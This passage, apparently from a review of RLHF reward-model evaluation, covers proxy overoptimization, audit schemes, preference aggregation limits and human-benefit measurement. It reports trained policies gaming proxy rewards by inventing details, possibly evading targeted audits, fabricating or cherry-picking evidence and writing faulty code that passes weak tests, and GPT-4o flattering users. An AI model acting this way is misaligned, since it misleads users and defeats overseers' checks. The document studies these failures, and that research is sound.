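| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain not matched by the oracle | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
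|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before RL | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before RL | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Two proxies were trained on labels from the same oracle and had equal accuracy, but the policies trained with them behaved in opposite ways. Policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details about almost everything. Those trained with the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. Measuring the proxies' accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have revealed this difference.

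The invented details came from an error in the Qwen proxy, not in the oracle. On responses written before reinforcement learning, the proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the oracle scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below it. UltraFeedback prompts are rarely about things that don't exist, so the labels gave the proxy little chance to learn how the oracle scores such answers. In this respect the experiment worked as intended, because comparing the proxy with the oracle revealed the error.

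By contrast, the policies' tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer hardly changed. Both proxies scored such responses about the same as others. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the faults a proxy rewards but not those it fails to penalize.

The oracle's score levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues eventually turn down. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the KL penalty, and the drop was larger in one exploratory run with a weaker penalty. The unmatched share of the gain grew with training. In one run, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

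Proxies trained on more labels did better. With best-of-64 sampling, the unmatched share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Sharing a base model with the policy mattered much less. Proxies scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this gave policies no extra advantage during training.

Formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain when both policy and proxy were Qwen models, and for at most 4% with the Llama proxy. Longer responses were associated with 14% to 30% of the gain, depending on the policy and proxy, but this estimate is only a correlation and overlaps with the share from formatting.

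In a further test with the Qwen policy and proxy, Wang and colleagues audited some responses during training by scoring them with the oracle. They replaced the proxy's score with the oracle's for these responses and subtracted a penalty if the proxy's score was far too high. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, keeping the audit rate times the penalty constant. Outside LLM judges then compared the trained policy's responses with those it wrote before reinforcement learning.

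| Audits | Win rate with outside judges | Oracle's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 1.67 |
| 2% of responses, heavy fine | 67.2% | 1.72 |
| 5%, medium fine | 70.9% | 1.71 |
| 20%, light fine | 71.4% | 1.90 |
| Targeted at responses on which two proxies disagree | 73.1% | 1.67 |
| Every response scored by the oracle | 75.7% | 2.24 |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Two common remedies did worse than no audits. A length penalty gave a win rate of 60.4%, and scoring each response by the lower of two proxies' scores gave 61.4%.

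The policy may also have learned to avoid the targeted audits, though the evidence is weak. After step 100, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. The excess was 0.1% with random audits, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

### A second oracle

The simplest check on an oracle is to score the same responses with another one. Wang and colleagues' two Skywork oracles have different base models, yet their scores correlate at 0.925 and rank the same response higher in 91.4% of pairs. This agreement is weak evidence that either oracle is right, because both were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs and would probably share any systematic bias in them.

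We can compare 91.4% with what independent errors would produce. On the Chatbot Arena votes, V2 8B is right 77.3% of the time and V2 Qwen3 8B 70.6%. If their errors on those votes were independent, the two would agree on

0.773 × 0.706 + 0.227 × 0.294 ≈ 61%

of pairs. Wang and colleagues used different pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some shared errors are also harmless. When a visitor votes against the majority, two models that both predict the majority's choice are wrong together. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the two oracles as separate opinions.

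Averaging two such oracles helps little. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of c, averaging leaves (1 + c)/2 of the error variance. That is half if the errors are independent, but 95% if c is 0.9. Skywork's test is consistent with this, since combining the two 2024 models didn't improve agreement with people.

A second oracle from the same family still helps researchers catch errors that come from the base model or from chance in training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the Qwen-based oracle scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. Their results about kinship held with each oracle separately, so this small bias didn't produce them. To catch errors in the preference data, researchers need an oracle trained on different data, which rules out the many open reward models that share data with Skywork.

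### A judge from an unrelated family

Wang and colleagues also compared their oracle with judges unrelated to its base models. On 444 pairs, two Gemma 4 models agreed with the oracle 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 often chose the same position, first or second, when the two responses swapped places. It agreed with the oracle on 87.0% of the remaining pairs, or about 79% of all pairs if each undecided pair counts as half an agreement.

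The judges agreed with the oracle less often than the two Skywork models agreed with each other. This could be because the Skywork models share errors that the judges don't, but the judges' inconsistency also lowers their agreement. On a subset of the pairs, the Gemma judges' verdicts changed about 15% of the time when the order within the pair changed.

With 86% agreement, the arithmetic above is much more reassuring. If an oracle picks the new policy's response on 70% of prompts, a judge that agrees with the oracle on 86% of all the prompts must pick the new policy's response on at least 56%. But an agreement rate measured on ordinary pairs may not hold for responses from highly optimized policies, which are the ones that matter here.

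The audit results show that the two measures can diverge. The oracle gave the policy without audits and the policy with targeted audits the same average score, 1.67, while the outside judges' win rates differed by 6.5 points. Some of the divergence could come from comparing a mean score with a win rate. But a researcher who looked only at the oracle's mean would have seen no benefit from the targeted audits.

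Outside judges can confirm that a result doesn't depend on one family of models, but not that people would agree with it, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share a bias toward confident or neatly formatted answers. Wang and colleagues collected no human preferences, so their figures of 41% to 66% measure how far the proxy's gains went unmatched in the scores of two Skywork models rather than in human judgments.

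### When the reference score falls

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that the proxy's score rose while the oracle's fell, but it does not conclude that the policy got worse.

They studied creative writing, using generative reward models instead of scalar ones. Their oracle was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two human-written stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judges, one that gave only a verdict and one that reasoned first. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' choices between the policies' latest stories.

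The judges that reasoned were more accurate on human-written stories at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak in the oracle's ratings. The oracle also rated a policy trained with a 79.2% accurate reasoning judge above one trained with the same judge after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The reasoning and verdict-only judges were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the lower peaks.

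Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of the time. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under the reasoning judge that trained it but fell from 803 to 502 under the oracle. They call this a divergence between the proxy (the reasoning judge) and the reference (the oracle), not a decline in quality as people would judge it.

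Their caution is justified. The oracle was trained on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether it still predicts human choices on stories from a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. Its ratings may have become less accurate, rather than the stories getting worse. The ratings also fluctuated, with another policy's rising by 128 points in ten steps, though a fall of 300 is probably too large to be noise.

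High ratings from the oracle are just as uncertain. When one policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Someone who read several of them would surely notice, but an oracle that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize the repetition.

When Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies of each kind, it chose the one trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the check neither confirmed nor contradicted the oracle. They also suggest, but haven't run, a test comparing the oracle with the model it was built from, on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two increasingly agreed as training went on, the oracle's scores might be reverting to its base model's preferences. The same test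 would work for a Skywork oracle if researchers trained a second reward model from the same base on different data.

### A human-rated sample

Having people compare some of the trained policies' responses is the only one of these checks that directly measures what people prefer. The responses have to come from the policies at the end of training. Skywork found that V2 8B agreed with people 81.2% of the time on a fixed test set, which doesn't show how well the model scores responses from a policy trained to raise its score.

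The sample doesn't need to be huge, but a small one can reveal only large differences. With 400 comparisons, a human win rate of 55% is two standard errors from an even split. With 60, as in each of the human evaluations in the *ODIN* study, the win rate has to reach 63% to be that many standard errors away.

Researchers can make better use of the labels by sampling separately from the prompts where the oracle favours each policy. This gives them the two agreement rates in the worked example, and they can then correct the oracle's win rate:

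human win rate = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

where w is the oracle's win rate for the new policy, a is the agreement where the oracle favours the new policy, and b is the agreement where it favours the old one. If w is 70% and both agreement rates are 86%, 400 human labels combined with the oracle's verdicts on a large set of prompts are as informative as about 760 labels alone. If both rates are 62%, they are worth only about 420, and the oracle has contributed almost nothing.

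The correction applies only to the policies in the sample. A new training method may exploit different errors, so it needs new labels. Raters can also make the same mistakes as a proxy. A rater who doesn't look up a law may well prefer the response that confidently describes it, even though the law doesn't exist.

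## Why does a higher score not show that people are better off?

A higher score shows that the oracle ranks the new policy's responses above the old one's. It takes four inferences to get from the score to human utility, which is how much a response benefits the people it affects. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One response encourages the plan and another sets out the risks.

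1. From the oracle's score to the choices of the people behind its labels. If the encouraging response scores higher, would those people have picked it?
2. From those people to the people who will use the system. Would someone whose own savings are at stake make the same choice?
3. From a quick choice to a considered judgment. Would this user still prefer the encouraging response after reading the restaurant's accounts?
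4. From that judgment to an actual benefit. Will the user be better off a year later for having received it?

A controlled experiment with an oracle tests none of the four, because a reward model supplies both the labels and the final scores, and no person reads the responses. It shows only which training method gets higher scores from this oracle.

Modest losses at each step between the score and actual benefit add up. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.7, and the errors were unrelated, the score's correlation with actual benefit would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Training can weaken this correlation further, because it favours responses that the oracle scores too highly.

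### From the oracle to the users

A higher score from a Skywork model is limited evidence that people prefer a response. Other models produced most of the labels used to train the Skywork models, and the 2024 8B model agrees with only 62% of Chatbot Arena votes.

The second step depends on who the labellers are. Fewer than 20 annotators produced Skywork's human labels. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) contrasts the few thousand people who typically supply preference labels with the billions who may use the resulting models. A doctor and a patient want different information about a diagnosis, and the same person wants a different answer under time pressure than when casually exploring a topic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly notes that a single default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million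 weekly users.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who needed the grant.

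Recruiting more low-income labellers would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even if the labellers were a perfect sample of the users, low-income students could still be a minority.

### What a vote leaves out

Suppose that 60 of 100 users gain 1 unit more from response A than from response B, while the other 40 gain 5 units more from B. Everyone picks the response that benefits them more. A wins by 60 votes to 40, and the Bradley-Terry model that best fits the votes gives A a lead of

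log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41 points

But A's average advantage in benefit is

0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 5 = −1.4 units per person

so B is the better response by 1.4 units. All four inferences hold for each individual here, since the votes come from the users themselves and everyone chooses correctly. The error comes from adding up votes that record which response is better for someone but not by how much. Collecting more votes doesn't help. If the 40 users gained 50 units from B instead of 5, the votes and the scores would be exactly the same, though B's lead would be 19.4 units.

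The example assumes that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. Someone who rejects such comparisons can't tell whether A or B is better, only that more people would choose A.

We could learn more from the votes if people were less decisive. Suppose each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a unit of benefit worth one point. The 60 users who prefer A gain little from it, so they pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40 pick B 99% of the time. A's share of the vote drops to 44%, and the fitted scores correctly put B first. If users are five times as sensitive to the same differences, A's share rises to almost 60% and the fitted scores wrongly put A first again.

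### Borda count and hidden context

With more than two responses, the fitted scores depend on which responses people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by the average probability that people pick it over the alternatives.

Under this rule, the scores can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B the second best and C the worst, and people choose as follows:

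| Comparison | Share who pick the better response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 52% |
| A against C | 55% |
| B against C | 73% |

A wins an average of 53.5% of its comparisons and B wins 60.5%, so B gets the highest score. A would win a direct vote against B, but B scores higher because of the comparisons with C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some population for which it ranks responses incorrectly by average benefit, however many comparisons it receives. They also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking is right if the differences between individual benefits and the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because information about the grant matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others.

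"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" reports an experiment on HH-RLHF, in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the annotator was answering, so the question is hidden context. The experiment compared the scores of a safe and a harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreak prompts. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Another model predicted a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the figure from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

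### How much benefit can preference training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case. They define a training method's distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. Each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by their own Bradley-Terry models:

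P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid(k × (utility of x − utility of y))

The constant k measures how decisively people choose. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For standard RLHF without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion is at most the square of this number. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in the analysis.

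| k | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with k = 5 shows where the unavoidable loss comes from. One user in 100 gets 1 unit of benefit from a special response and nothing from the others. The remaining 99 users get 0.004 units from every response except the special one, which gives them nothing. Every response then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so the comparisons can't identify the special one, even though its average benefit of 0.01 units per person is about two and a half times that of any other response.

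A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in k. A simplified version of their construction has three responses, again with k = 5:

| | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Response C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

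If nearly all the labelled comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A. This is harmless if the policy can learn to write C. But if the starting policy almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps C rare, training can only move the policy toward A or B. It moves the policy toward B, which provides about 85% less benefit than A would have.

This result holds only when the responses in the labelled pairs differ greatly from those the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match. Open reward models are often used in the riskier case, where the two differ, because their training pairs contain responses from many other language models. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit a typical training run loses.

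Gölz and colleagues also analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well in direct comparisons against any other policy within the KL limit, without scoring each response. Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the limit, but some distortion remains because it learns from the same votes.

Gârbacea proposes training models on each user's preferences instead of combining everyone's. In the 60/40 example, giving each user the response that suits them would bring 2 more units per person than giving everyone A, and 0.6 more than giving everyone B. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized models, and acknowledges that personalization can create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier. Personalization also leaves the last two inferences untested. A model fitted to one user's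 choices would learn that this user likes encouragement about the restaurant, whether or not the restaurant is a good investment.

### No score means "helpful enough"

Comparisons also can't show whether any of the responses helps. If one response recommends five times the safe dose of a drug and another recommends ten times, people will prefer the first, and a reward model may score it 4 points higher. A policy that switches from the second response to the first has improved, but it still recommends a dangerous dose.

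Because each prompt's scores can shift by any constant, a developer can't pick a score of 10, say, and treat every response above it as good enough. Latham and Moharrami point out that a requirement relative to the starting policy, on the same prompts, avoids this problem:

average score of the new policy − average score of the starting policy ≥ required improvement

But this still measures improvement in score points. To judge whether the new policy is good enough, we also need outside evidence of how good the starting policy was.

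### Choices made with limited attention

The third inference fails if people choose before they notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a labeller's choice as

log-odds of picking A = default tendency + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are those the labeller would assign after considering everything relevant. The default tendency covers influences such as a familiar format.

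With no default tendency, A gets 60% of the votes when the value difference is 0.4 and attention is full, and also when the difference is 4 and attention is 0.1. In the first case the responses are nearly equal, while in the second A is much better but the reason is hard to see, as with a subtle factual error in B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same small lead in both cases.

Uneven attention can also produce the win rates in the three-response table above. C's faults might be obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. The majority would still be right about every pair, but the scores would put B above A.

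Collecting more labels is an inefficient way to make up for annotators' low attention. The number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1 / attention², so a tenth of the attention requires 100 times as many labels. If attention varies between comparisons in unknown ways, even unlimited labels may not reveal the right ranking. Giving annotators more time or better tools addresses the problem more directly. This fits Skywork's finding that human labels improved its reward models much more when annotators used search engines and AI assistants.

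Xing also found cycles in Chatbot Arena votes, where voters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. The cycles were too strong to be sampling noise, and no single set of scores can represent them. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but differences in taste between voters can too.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and correctness. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

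Two reward models scored answers to the story questions, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. This rule imitated the student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which responses came from the trained policies.

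| Task and reward | Change in approval | Human judgments that were wrong | Change in approval of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Stories, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely increased on either task. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues report that the trained policies invented or cherry-picked evidence to support wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

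The paper presented this as a result of standard training, but other researchers disputed that after inspecting the code. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the policy usually didn't have the text it needed to find the right answer. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. Under those conditions, a policy can increase its reward only by producing arguments that sound convincing without evidence to support them. When the critics reran the experiment with the Arena reward model, the trained policy picked the same option about 98% of the time.

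The critics then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, accuracy was lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore mattered a lot, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. The critics tested only this one setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They found a milder version of the problem in programming, where about 30% of the task descriptions were cut short.

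The original team replied that cutting texts short is common in training software. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. That is reasonable to study, but the critics say the paper doesn't mention that the story was withheld. The experiment is better evidence that training can reward bluffing when nobody checks the source than that ordinary RLHF usually rewards it. It still shows that people's approval can rise without any gain in correctness, so approval is an unreliable measure of benefit.

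### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

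One cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of positive results from A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no test specifically for excessive friendliness.

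The third and fourth inferences failed here, not the first two. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users rather than from a reward model or hired annotators, and OpenAI still judged the result to be worse for them. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

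This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't come from a controlled experiment. The company changed several things at once, so the ratings may not explain all of the sycophancy, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. But an open reward model used as an oracle could easily give a higher score to a similar update, since those researchers have tested also reward agreement with the user to some degree.

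### Predicting how much people's ratings will rise

Ratings on a scale record something that votes leave out, namely how much better one response is than another. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use them to predict how much human-rated quality will rise when developers optimize a proxy score. Their method works as follows:

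1. Collect at least two human ratings for each item in a sample, and score the same items with the proxy.
2. Imagine giving higher-scoring items more weight, in proportion to e^(t × score). A larger t means stronger optimization, and d is the resulting KL divergence.
3. Predict the rise in the average human rating as A × √d + B × d.

The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance between rating and score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. It measures how fast ratings rise at first. If B is negative, the gain is already levelling off.

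In one test, Choi and colleagues used version 0.2 of the 8B Skywork model as the proxy on 1,600 summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They estimated the coefficients from 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. At d = 0.10, the average gain was 0.067 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.011. Without the B term, the error was 0.016.

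The coefficients show differences that a single correlation would hide. Selecting by the Skywork score was at first about equally good for coherence (A = 0.26) and consistency (A = 0.27). But B was close to zero for coherence and −0.20 for consistency, so the gains in consistency would soon shrink as selection became stronger.

These predictions apply only to very weak optimization. Choi and colleagues checked them up to d = 0.10, but choosing the better of two responses already gives a d of about 0.19, and the policies in the PILAF experiment ended with a d of 15 to 35. Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on the Skywork model's choices. Its gain, which they measured with another reward model rather than human raters, was only about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

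The method still improves on reporting the proxy's score alone, because it predicts the result in units taken from human ratings. But it only relates the score to rated quality, and only for raters and responses like those in the sample. A rater who overlooks a false claim will still overlook it when rating on a scale, so the last two inferences remain untested.

### In defence of preferences

For many requests, people's preferences are the best evidence available. A joke is judged mainly by whether people find it funny, and users usually know their own goals better than a researcher does. Even the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were informative, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

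Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If annotators could state the size of their benefit, some would exaggerate it. Under Borda count, annotators can still gain by misreporting which response they prefer, but each comparison counts only once.

Many papers that use an oracle, such as the one on SEA, claim only to compare algorithms, and the oracle doesn't have to be right about what benefits people for that purpose. The criticism applies when a paper or its readers treat a higher score as evidence that the model is more helpful.

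Replacing the oracle with people doesn't fully solve the problem either. Even before RLHF, the people in the story experiment were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Human studies are also often too small to detect modest differences. Most importantly, asking people which response they prefer tests only the first inference, or the first two if the participants are typical users.

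### Measuring the benefit itself

For questions with checkable answers, task success is the most practical direct measure. Measuring how well people do with the policy's help is more informative than measuring the policy's own accuracy. The story experiment comes close to this, since participants read the policy's argument and then decided which answer was correct, with the story at hand. They were right 59.2% of the time with the original policy and 51.8% with the one trained on the Arena reward model, so they chose the correct answer less often with the policy that people approved of more often. A group working without any policy would show whether either version helped at all.

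Delayed ratings address OpenAI's complaint about short-term feedback. Researchers could have a user rate some code immediately, then ask a week later whether it worked and whether the user would choose the same response again. Comparing the answers would show what the first rating missed. Some users won't answer the second time, so researchers have to check whether those users were more or less satisfied at first than the users who did.

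A randomized trial gives each user one of two policies at random and compares what happens to the two groups. OpenAI's A/B tests had nearly the right design, but the results that persuaded the company were users' evaluations of the model. The same kind of test could measure whether students who studied with a chatbot do better on an exam taken without it, or whether a customer's problem comes back.

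Such trials need many more participants than an oracle experiment needs prompts. If 50% of users succeed with the old policy and 55% with the new one, a trial needs about 800 users per group for the difference to be two standard errors from zero. For a difference of 2 percentage points, it needs about 5,000 per group.

Even a good trial can miss people who never use the system. If a model writes an advertisement that hides a flat's faults, the landlord may be delighted with it and may let the flat sooner. The response would succeed on both the landlord's rating and the measured outcome, but a full measure of human utility would also include the tenant.
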